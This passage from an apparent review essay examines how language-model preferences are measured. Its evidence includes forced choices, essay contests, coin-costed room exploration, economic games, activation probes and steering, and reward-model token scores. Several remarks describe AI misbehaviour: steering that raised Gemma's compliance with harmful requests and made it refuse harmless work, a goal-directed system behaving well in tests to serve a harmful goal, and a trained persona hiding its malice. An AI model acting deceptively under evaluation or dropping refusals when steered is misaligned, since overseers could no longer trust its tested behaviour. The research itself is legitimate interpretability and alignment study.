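|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
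| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the request for effort made one in 25. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect of a preferred outcome ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which is consistent with at most a small effect. A request for effort lengthened essays by 17 words and incident reports by 66, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by 0.3 and 1.6 words.

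Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the promised outcomes were too weak to matter. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger gaps in essay quality, and models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a contest with nothing at stake. The models were capable of better work, since asking them for effort produced clearly better essays than an ordinary prompt, while offering preferred outcomes did not. Letting the models reason before writing also made no difference.

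Zhou and Ackerman chose writing tasks because, in preliminary work, strong encouragement did not raise models' scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests. If models already try as hard as they can on a test, no preference could make them do better. Slama and colleagues' accuracy results might therefore understate how much preferences can affect performance on tasks with more room for variation, but Zhou and Ackerman found no effect on their writing tasks either.

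The models may have recognized that the contest was invented. Two findings make this less likely but don't rule it out. Harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did lower the quality of the writing. Also, when the models reasoned first, two other language models read the reasoning and judged that it seldom expressed suspicion and more often treated the offer as real. But a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might write worse when a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes that anyone will fund them. The results for harmful outcomes therefore show that models respond to the text of a promise, but not that they believe it.

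Other researchers, however, have found that models' reports of how much a task motivates them agree with the tasks they choose. But those experiments compared different tasks, and a model that reports liking a task may partly be predicting that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what followed from success. *Value Leakage* (2026), which has a design closer to theirs, reports that how long models persisted in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. A model could persist longer for one recipient without producing better work, but this is still the kind of effect on effort that did not appear in the essay contests.

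Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences measured by forced choice are not desires that motivate behaviour, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their results well, but the second needs more care because a preference can affect people without changing how hard a model tries. A model that ranks nationalities unequally might write equally good essays for all of them and still favour some when a hospital asks it to allocate medicine. The donation advice suggests that a ranking is more likely to matter through decisions like this than through effort.

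The pattern so far may also depend on how closely the preference question matches the behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviours only weakly. It compares them with questions that ask about a person's intention to do one particular thing, based on a psychological theory called the theory of planned behaviour. By that standard, asking a model which country's people it would save is a poor way to predict the quality of its translations.

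### Stated preferences under costs and rewards

Researchers often measure how much an animal wants something by how much effort or discomfort it will accept to get it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted this idea to three Claude models. They aimed to measure welfare, assuming that if a system can be better or worse off at all, it is better off when more of its preferences are satisfied.

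Researchers first asked each model many times what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured topics such as AI and creativity. The models then explored a simulated building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between rooms, read letters or wait.

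Each model had ten sessions under each of three conditions. In the first, movement was free. In the second, the model received 200 coins after reading four letters and had to pay 20 to enter its favourite room and 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the third, the model earned 2 coins for entering its favourite room and 20 for entering the room with criticism. A model that ignored topic would get about 25 per cent of the letters it read from its favourite room.

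| Model | Favourite room's share, free | With entry costs | With entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

When movement was free, the stated preferences of the two newer models predicted where they went. Sonnet 4 started in its favourite room in every session, and Opus 4 did so in nine out of ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed almost no preference for the topics it had said it preferred. When rewards were added, Sonnet 4 read nearly twice as many critical letters as favourite ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent much of its time going in and out of the highest-paying room and collected 1,150 coins on average.

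These figures don't show how much of a favourite topic a model would give up for coins, because the coins bought nothing except entry to rooms. In the sessions with costs, Opus 4 usually finished with well over 100 coins, so the prices hardly limited it. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend. Both Claude 4 models also misunderstood the prices at times, and Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. A model may therefore avoid an expensive room because it has little preference for the room's contents or because it has miscounted its coins.

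Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coin-collecting is similarly ambiguous. The model could have valued coins more than conversation, or it could have treated the rising coin count as a score to maximise, as many games in its training data would encourage. Changing what the coins could buy would help separate these explanations. If the model knew the coins were worthless, only the second explanation would predict that it kept collecting them.

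Tagliabue and Dung also gave the three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model, a 42-item human questionnaire on aspects of well-being such as autonomy and purpose in life. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. They asked each item in a fresh conversation and repeated the questionnaire 20 times under each wording. Opus 4 averaged 177.7 with the plain wording and 204.0 when it also had to put its answer in a code block. This shift was far larger than the variation between repetitions, which had a standard deviation under 5 for both wordings. Sonnet 4's average rose from 170.3 to 198.0 when the prompt told it to dislike cats.

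The models' reports of their well-being were coherent but not stable. Their answers changed significantly in 16 of the 19 usable comparisons with the plain wording. Within each wording, however, the answers were consistent with each other, even on items that expressed the same idea in reverse. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another when someone nudges the dial.

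### Fitting values and decisions together

Most of these tests treat a mismatch between preferences and behaviour as a failure of prediction, but the mismatch could instead come from how the model makes decisions. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and decision-making together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using what they call the Preference-Behavior Model.

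It describes outcomes by the model's own total payoff X, its partner's total payoff Y and an environmental result E. The utility of an outcome is

U = { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE } / 10,

where m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight given to the partner's payoff, q is the weight on inequality and e is the weight on the environment. If a is 0, the model values only its own money, and if a is 1, it values only its partner's. A positive q means that it dislikes a gap between the two payoffs, and a negative q means that it likes one. The weights m, e and the size of q add up to 1, which fixes the scale that choices alone leave open.

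Five more numbers describe how the model turns these values into actions:

- the discount factor δ, which sets how much it values later rounds compared with the present one
- the planning parameter ω, which is the probability that it considers only the current round
- the precision β, which sets how reliably it picks better actions
- the repetition bias, which makes it more or less likely to repeat its previous action
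- the lapse rate ε, which is the probability that it picks an action at random.

To predict a choice, the researchers calculate the value of every action twice, once looking ahead to the end of the game and once looking only at the current round. The noisy choice rule and the repetition bias turn each set of values into probabilities. The final probability of an action is

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_far + ωP_near] + ε/n,

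where P_far and P_near are the probabilities from the two calculations and n is the number of available actions. The researchers then look for the combinations of values and decision parameters that make the observed choices most probable, weighted by their prior expectations.

### A selfish choice from short planning

Suppose two players share a stock of fish. A model can take extra fish now and gain 4 tokens, but the stock will then shrink and each player will earn 3 tokens less in the next round. Ignore inequality and the environment. The value of taking the fish, compared with leaving them, is

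4(1 − a) − 3δ.

The gain counts only to the extent that the model values its own payoff, while the loss counts in full, apart from discounting, because both players lose the same amount.

With no discounting (δ = 1), a model that gives its partner no weight (a = 0) gets 4 − 3 = 1, so it takes the fish. A model that weights both players equally (a = 0.5) gets 2 − 3 = −1, so it leaves them. But if the second model considers only the current round, it leaves out the future loss and takes the fish for a value of 2. It also takes them if it looks ahead but discounts the next round by more than a third.

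The two explanations can also predict exactly the same probabilities. With precision set at 20 and no lapses or repetition, a nearly selfish model with a = 0.07 that always plans ahead takes the fish 81 per cent of the time. So does a model with a = 0.5 that considers only the current round in 80 per cent of its decisions. Observing this choice even a million times would not distinguish the two models.

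Other choices would distinguish the two models. Suppose a game has one round, and taking 4 tokens immediately makes the partner lose 6. Planning no longer matters, and the model that cares equally about both players now refuses because 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 is negative. The nearly selfish model still takes the tokens. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the length of the games from one to five rounds, along with the payoffs, the environmental stakes and the partner's behaviour. Even so, they say that fitting everything together does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

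When a model's choices fit more than one explanation, the result depends partly on the researchers' prior expectations. Abels and colleagues treat every value of a as equally likely, but they expect models to plan ahead on most decisions. Their prior density for always planning ahead is 125 times the density for considering only the current round 80 per cent of the time. Given the fish choice alone, their method would therefore strongly favour the selfish interpretation. The prior is reasonable for a capable model, but the low altruism estimate would come more from the prior than from the observed choice.

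Because precision cannot be negative, the choice rule also excludes the explanation that an agent reliably picks whatever it values least, as Armstrong and Mindermann's does.

### Preferences in games and in separate choices

Abels and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, in three games with a scripted partner. In the public goods game, a contribution costs the giver money but raises the players' combined earnings. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they together contribute too little. In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that can run out. The researchers used 500 versions of each game and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how much the models' choices varied.

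They also estimated the same weights from 15 instruments made up of one-off choices, ten of them established and five new. In some, the model divided money between itself and another person, and in others it chose between money and an environmental benefit.

With no instructions about what to value, the models gave their own and other people's payoffs roughly equal weight in the one-off choices, but in every game the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. Inequality had little weight in either setting.

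The fitted planning parameters cannot explain this gap, because it persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves in that round than the preferences from the one-off choices predicted. Their partners often did well too, especially in the collective-risk and common-pool games. This doesn't show concern for the partners, because a selfish player may also contribute to prevent a loss that would hit both players, or hold back from a resource because overuse reduces its own earnings.

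The gap could have other explanations. The prompt told the model what rule its partner would follow, so the model might have treated the partner as part of the game's rules rather than as someone whose payoff mattered. The environmental comparison is also less direct than the monetary one, because the one-off choices included specific environmental causes while the games used a numerical environmental score, and a model may value the two differently. Under either explanation, the fitted weights would be correct for each setting but would be poor measures of a general attitude to other people or to nature.

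The researchers then gave the models 24 persona profiles that described different priorities in words, such as caring only about the environment, or equally about one's own and other people's money. Overall, the estimated weights correlated strongly with the instructed ones, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off choices. But the two could differ widely in some cases. When the instructions put all the weight on the environment, the average estimate of that weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game and only 0.423 in the common-pool game.

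To test whether such departures were real, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in games they had left out of the fit. Predictions were better when they estimated the preferences from behaviour than when they assumed that the models valued exactly what the instructions described, even when they let the decision parameters vary under that assumption. Predictions also got worse when they estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice.

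Abels and colleagues also used the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those for an ideal player with the instructed preferences. But the ideal player almost never makes mistakes, so on measures that penalise confident errors, any model that allowed for some randomness would have an advantage, even if its preferences were wrong. It is more telling that the transferred parameters usually did at least as well at picking the single most likely action.

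The agreement between games is also limited evidence about the models' own values. The personas ranged from complete indifference to total concern, so a model that followed its instructions in every game would produce high correlations between games. These correlations are good evidence that a persona's priorities carry over from one game to another, but weaker evidence about the default assistant, which was given no priorities.

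### Other ways of linking values to choices

Economists have estimated similar quantities from simpler decisions. Abels and colleagues report that Cook and colleagues (2026) measured language models' aversion to inequality from decisions about how to divide money, and their discounting from a series of job offers. Simple decisions make it easier to see how the assumed formula affects the estimates.

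Suppose a model has 10 tokens and can give some to another person. In a basic theory of inequality aversion, the model's utility is its own share minus g times the gap between the two shares. Giving away one token reduces its share by 1 and the gap by 2, so it should give nothing if g is below ½ and half the tokens if g is above ½. It should not give 3 in either case. If it does, researchers can explain the same gift in different ways. A researcher who assumes noisy choice will estimate a g that depends on the amount of noise. Another might assume that dislike of inequality grows with the square of the gap, and would then find that giving 3 is exactly right when g is 1/16.

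Dividing a fixed sum also cannot separate a dislike of inequality from concern for the other person, because each token given away, up to half, both reduces inequality and benefits the other person. Abels and colleagues separated the two motives by adding choices in which they conflict, such as whether to give more to a partner who is already ahead. The near-zero weight on inequality they found therefore need not contradict a higher estimate from division tasks alone.

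When a model chooses between job offers, the accuracy of an estimate of its discounting also depends on the assumption about which offers it expects. If it accepts 90 today when it expects an offer of 100 tomorrow, it must discount tomorrow's offer by more than 10 per cent. If it expects only 80, accepting 90 is not evidence of impatience.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities for the unknown facts, record its decision, and work out how bad each possible error would have to be to best justify that decision. For example, if a model puts the chance of a disease at 20 per cent and recommends treatment, it must regard a missed case as at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This assumes that the model acts on the probability it reports. If it actually decides as though the chance were 50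 per cent, the missed case need only be as bad as the unnecessary treatment, and the apparent caution comes partly from a mistaken belief.

Cognitive scientists use related models to study polite speech, and Murthy and colleagues (2025) used cognitive models to study how language models trade one value against another. In a model of politeness, a speaker weighs being informative against being kind, and both depend on what the listener will understand. Suppose the assistant reviewing a weak novel thinks the book deserves two stars out of five. It can tell the author that the book needs work or that it is promising. The informational value of a reply is the logarithm of the probability that the author infers two stars, and its social value is the average number of stars the author infers.

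Suppose an author who hears "needs work" infers two stars with probability 0.5 and two stars on average, while an author who hears "promising" infers two stars with probability 0.1 and four stars on average. If the weights on information and kindness add up to 1, the assistant should choose "needs work" only if its weight on information is above about 0.55. Now suppose the author knows that reviewers use "promising" as a polite way to criticise, and so infers two stars from it with probability 0.3 and three stars on average. The assistant should then choose "needs work" only if its weight on information is above about 0.66. A researcher who sees the assistant choose "needs work" will therefore ascribe a stronger commitment to honesty to it if they assume the author understands polite hints.

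## Evidence from inside the network

In the fishing game, a nearly selfish model that always plans ahead takes the fish as often as an impartial one that usually considers only the current round. A researcher might be able to tell them apart by looking inside the network, because the first model has to work out next round's loss at every decision and the second at only about one in five. But the researcher would have to find which of the many thousands of unlabeled numbers the network computes represent that loss.

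### Activations, probes and steering

A network turns input into output in a series of steps called layers, and the numbers it computes in each layer are its activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. In Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, each layer has 5,376 activations for every token.

A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on activations. If x is the list of activations at one point in the network, the probe computes

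score = w·x + b,

where w holds one coefficient for each activation, and w·x means multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding up the results. Researchers choose w and b to make the scores match something they already know, such as the fitted utility of a task, and then test the probe on new cases. One can also think of w as a direction, since adding a multiple of w to the activations raises the score.

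An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, and only one of them affects the model's choices. A probe that reads the other will predict the choices perfectly, although changing that activation would not affect them. Researchers can test whether a direction w affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations while the network runs. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction can influence behaviour, but the network may not normally rely on it. Testing that requires removing the direction.

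A linear probe also assigns each option its own value whether or not the network does. Kirin (2026) makes this point in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, about probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred. A preference might exist only in the comparison, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no hand has a value of its own. But a probe trained on the difference between two replies computes w·(x_A − x_B), which equals w·x_A − w·x_B, so it gives each reply a separate score and subtracts one from the other. Kirin's probe picked the preferred reply about 61 per cent of the time, though an earlier version of the paper reported 84.5 per cent.

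### A network that went to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that other researchers had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so "goes to the cheese" and "goes to the top-right corner" fitted the network's behaviour equally well. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the fork where the two routes parted, correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would.

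Mini and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 grids of activations, 11 of which had high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 grids with values recorded in a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if the cheese was in the same place. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

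Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 grids, so the network must also track the cheese's position outside those grids. Mini and colleagues call this a goal representation, but it could just as well be a perception. Someone looking for cheese will also walk to the wrong place if you change their belief about where it is. The edits show that the marked position guides the route, but they don't isolate what makes the network go towards that position instead of away from it.

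Later work has found plans as well as positions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make it unsolvable. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the agent itself, rather than the probe, had computed much of this information. The predicted pushes usually formed connected paths, and altering them inside the network steered the agent. This is good evidence against describing the agent as a bundle of habits. But it mostly concerns the agent's planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the researchers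 already knew from the training set-up what the agent was supposed to achieve.

An agent that misses its target may have a different goal or may have the facts wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through small grids to a goal square. They decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. But with only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will sometimes make the model's mistake look right by chance. Over all moves, the model's behaviour also matched the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87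 per cent against 82.5). Replacing activations at a single layer had no effect on the moves, so Arghal and colleagues had to change every layer at once.

### A direction that predicts choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call an evaluative representation, an internal state that represents how favourable something is to the model. The maze study had not isolated such a state. For example, a model might represent ice cream as good, which is an evaluation, or as cold, which is only a description.

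They had Gemma-3-27B and a larger open model, Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, requests for stories and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task using Mazeika and colleagues' method, then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the prompt. Because the prompt contained only one task, the probe could not be detecting the result of a comparison.

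| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Same, for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Change in choices from steering, in percentage points | 94 | 6 |

A probe could produce the first two results by detecting a task's topic, since these models generally rank harmful requests low. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. This probe predicted the utilities less well for both models, especially on new topics. That is some evidence against the topic explanation, but a large language model's activations may simply contain a richer description of the task than the encoder's output does.

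A better test keeps the task the same and changes how much the model favours it. When the prompt included "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). The scores also followed the choices when instructions conflicted, such as when a model told to love maths and dislike cheese got a maths problem about cheese. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma, the probe ranked the task that matched the interest first out of 50.

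They then steered Gemma's choices by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. At a strength of 6 per cent of the activations' typical size, Gemma chose the task with the direction added about 99 per cent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6 per cent strength after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory, but selecting the strength this way is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

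Steering hardly worked on Qwen, even though the probe predicted its utilities better. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, but making the steering up to 40 times stronger did not help. Qwen uses only some of its parts to process each token, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that such models may need a different steering method. The probe may instead detect activations that accompany Qwen's preferences but don't affect its choices.

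Gemma's preference direction can control its choices but is not necessary for them. Removing the direction left the model's choice unchanged in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, whereas removing a random direction lowered agreement with the original choices to between 75 and 96 per cent. Gilg and colleagues infer that many other directions contribute to the choice. They also allow that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part to matter, but the effect of removing random directions counts against that.

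The direction might not represent preference specifically. It could represent general willingness, since steering Gemma along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, and steering the other way made the model refuse harmless ones. However, strong positive steering also led the model to turn down some work as beneath it, which general willingness would not explain. The probe could also separate true statements from false ones, even though it was trained only on task choices.

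### Whose preference the direction encodes

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on the default assistant's choices, then instructed Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who takes pleasure in cruelty. They wrote the beginning of Gemma's reply so that it was already carrying out either a harmful task or a harmless one on the same topic, and compared the probe's scores. A negative difference means the harmless task scored higher.

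| Predictor | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

If the direction encoded only the assistant's preferences, or if it encoded harmlessness, the evil persona's scores should have stayed negative. Their change of sign suggests that the direction encodes what the active persona favours. But the sign changed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after the model's reply. In Gemma after the user's message, and in Qwen at either point, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it.

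The assistant's probe also predicted the evil persona's utilities from that persona's activations, with a correlation of +0.243. The two personas' utilities correlated at −0.146, so a probe that always reported the assistant's preferences should have done no better than that. Across seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, every probe did better on every other persona than expected from the similarity of their utilities. Steering along the assistant's direction also controlled the choices of all the personas, and could make the evil one choose helpful tasks. This is evidence that the direction does more than make a model obey its persona instructions.

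But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Gilg and colleagues also compared each probe's predictions with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and of the persona that was active. Excluding the default assistant, the correlation averaged 0.67 for the training persona and 0.43 for the active one. The probes therefore pick up both a signal that the personas share and one specific to the training persona.

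The shared signal fits the conditional value described earlier, in which the weights lead the model to favour whatever the active persona favours. On that reading, the direction is a property of the weights that represents the active persona's preferences. Some people suspect that a single agent with fixed preferences lies beneath all the personas, but Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of one and found none. The unexplained part of the predictions reflected the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

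Personas created by further training gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe still worked on characters trained into the weights, including one that hid its malice. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes trained on either the sadist or the assistant barely predicted the other's preferences (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Whether personas share a representation of preferences may therefore depend on the size of the model or on how the persona was created.

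### What the probe inherits from the forced choice

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce utilities derived from forced choices between two tasks. The probe therefore depends on the options offered, the lack of a "no preference" answer and the choice rule. The choice rule also determines the probe's sign. If every utility were reversed, an equally accurate probe would point in the opposite direction, and steering would work just as well.

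Several controls reduce the worry that the probe has learned only how this experiment works. The probe predicted utilities in topics it had never seen. When Gilg and colleagues removed each of the five collections of tasks in turn and refitted everything, the new utilities correlated with the old at 0.931 or more, and the direction stayed similar. Steering also changed open-ended replies, where the model was not choosing between tasks. Only the steering test departs from the original way of measuring preferences. Leaving out collections of tasks tests whether the results depend on which tasks are offered, but the model still has to pick one of two.

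The non-uniqueness found in behaviour also appears inside the network. Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction from Gemma's recorded activations and trained a new probe on what was left, which predicted the utilities of new tasks almost as well as the original. The new probe did much worse on new topics, which is a reason to prefer the original, but it tracked the preferences of other personas about equally well (a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58). The researchers claim that a preference direction exists, not that it is the only one.

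It would be more informative to train a probe on one instrument and test it on another. Hung's forced choices and points games ranked outcomes such as shutdown in almost unrelated ways. A researcher could train a probe on forced-choice utilities for these outcomes and read it while the model plays the points game. If the probe's scores correlated at 0.5 with the model's behaviour in the game, that would suggest the model uses a common internal state in both tasks, but in different ways. If the correlation was close to zero, the probe would probably have learned something specific to forced choice. If there does seem to be a shared state, steering it could test whether it affects the game, for instance whether the model gives up more points to avoid shutdown.

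Training a probe on each instrument and comparing the probes' directions would not be enough. The probes for Gilg and colleagues' seven personas pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average similarity of 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical, yet a probe for one persona predicted another's utilities at about 0.44.

### Whether interpretability needs behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods like these are too fragile to establish what a model believes or wants. It objects to a common procedure in which researchers list the features of a belief or desire, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has that belief or desire. The results can depend on which concepts the researchers tested. One truth probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Even a probe that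 works may be tracking something that usually goes with truth, such as what experts widely believe.

An internal state can also pass every item on the list and still be something else. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and speak and plan accordingly, without believing it. Friedman and Duede say that we can tell acceptance from belief by changing the evidence and the practical stakes and watching what the person does. They think the same test applies to desire, which involves what a system attends to and which reasons move it, as well as what it chooses. Perfect access to a network's internals might therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its desires.

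Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and biologists first studied their nervous systems using signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, the biologists learned that prey produce narrow signals and that broad ones are mainly for communication. Testing with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want research on language models to start the same way, by observing behaviour while varying the instructions, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They accept that work on internals is worth doing, but doubt that it will provide the largest part of the explanation.

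Some of Gilg and colleagues' results, particularly the failures in Qwen, support the charge of fragility. But their study differs from the procedure that Friedman and Duede criticise, because it started from behaviour, changed the context in several ways and checked whether the probe still matched the behaviour. The study covers a narrow range of behaviour, since nearly all of its measurements come from task choices.

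The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that some explanations predict the same behaviour in every context, as Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planner and reward do. Even when explanations predict different behaviour, a tester may not know which situations would reveal the difference. Anyone who never moved the cheese would have thought that the maze network reliably found it. Arghal and colleagues also point out that a system with a harmful goal might behave well in tests because doing so serves that goal. Internal methods can reveal a difference before it shows in behaviour, though researchers still need behavioural evidence to work out what an internal state represents.

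In Zhou and Ackerman's essay contests, models did not write better essays when promised outcomes they preferred. The essays cannot show whether the models registered the value of those outcomes while writing, but a researcher could combine both kinds of evidence by fitting a probe to the outcomes' utilities and tracking its score as the model writes. If the score rose for preferred outcomes while the essays stayed the same, the preference would be present but would not affect effort. A flat score would be harder to interpret, because the preference might be absent during writing or the probe might not work in that setting. Giving the model a forced choice partway through the essay would help, since the probe should predict that choice if it still works.

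## Values read from reward models

Gilg and colleagues had to search Gemma's activations for a direction whose score followed the model's preferences. A reward model has such a direction built in, because its last step is in effect a linear probe whose coefficients were trained to match people's choices. Anyone with the weights can submit a prompt and a response and get a score, without refusals or a forced choice.

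But each evaluation is only a score for one response to one prompt. To conclude that a reward model favours freedom over love, a researcher still has to choose the prompts, the responses to score, the words that count as expressing each value, and a way to combine scores across prompts.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token answer to a prompt, so they didn't have to choose which responses to test. They used ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark. All ten were based on versions of Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama and had 2 to 27 billion weights. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama,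 including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

Even two reward models from the same developer scored words differently. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to code in the Llama-based model.

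Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar prompt about the greatest thing, person or concept. On average, two reward models put a pair of items in the same order about 78 per cent of the time, and a reward model agreed with the users about 65 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. The users were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question ("Which do you rank higher?"), so their ranking is a rough standard. The disagreement among the reward models doesn't depend on that standard, and it is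 large for models that all do well on the same benchmark.

### What the score evaluates

When Christian and colleagues used a prompt asking for the worst thing ever, reward models gave negative words higher scores. The score measures how good a word is as an answer to the prompt, so a high score for "murder" here does not mean that the model favours murder.

Many tokens scored badly whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, and a few scored well both times, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own). If the scores measured only how good each thing is, reversing the question would reverse the ranking. In nine of the ten models, the scores separated positive words more finely when the question asked for the best thing, but only five models separated negative words more finely when it asked for the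 worst. Christian and colleagues compare this with people who attend to a holiday's attractions when choosing it and to its drawbacks when deciding whether to cancel.

The same comparison helps to interpret their most troubling result. "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring answers for the Llama-based model, and "blacks" was among the lowest for the Gemma-based one. EloEverything users ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues' explanation is that training data often contain the names of minorities in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe, so the model learns to penalise the mention itself. Another of their findings fits this explanation better than it fits contempt for these groups. When they searched for the short answers that the Gemma-based model scored worst, they found "Jews"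 for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A model that ranked Jews low as people should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. They point out that penalising the mention can still do harm, by discouraging a policy from mentioning these groups at all.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with each word's sentiment held constant. The number of models with a significant link between word frequency and score fell from ten to two for "best" and from eight to five for "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for "worst". They suspect that the starting model's tendency to predict common words carried over into the scores. Some of the preference for common words could also be sensible, since someone who asks for a single word probably wants one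 they know.

### From single words to full responses

Annotators mostly compare whole responses, so a reward model's score for a single token is an extrapolation from very different text. Christian and colleagues also searched for high- and low-scoring longer answers by starting from a string such as "x x x" and repeatedly swapping tokens. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at about 4.6 on its own and 9.0 with asterisks around it, the marks that make text bold. The asterisks added several times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle", which scored 3.9. The highest-scoring long answers were ungrammatical and full of emoji. This kind of search finds extremes that a policy would rarely write, so it is weak evidence of how the model ranks ordinary replies.

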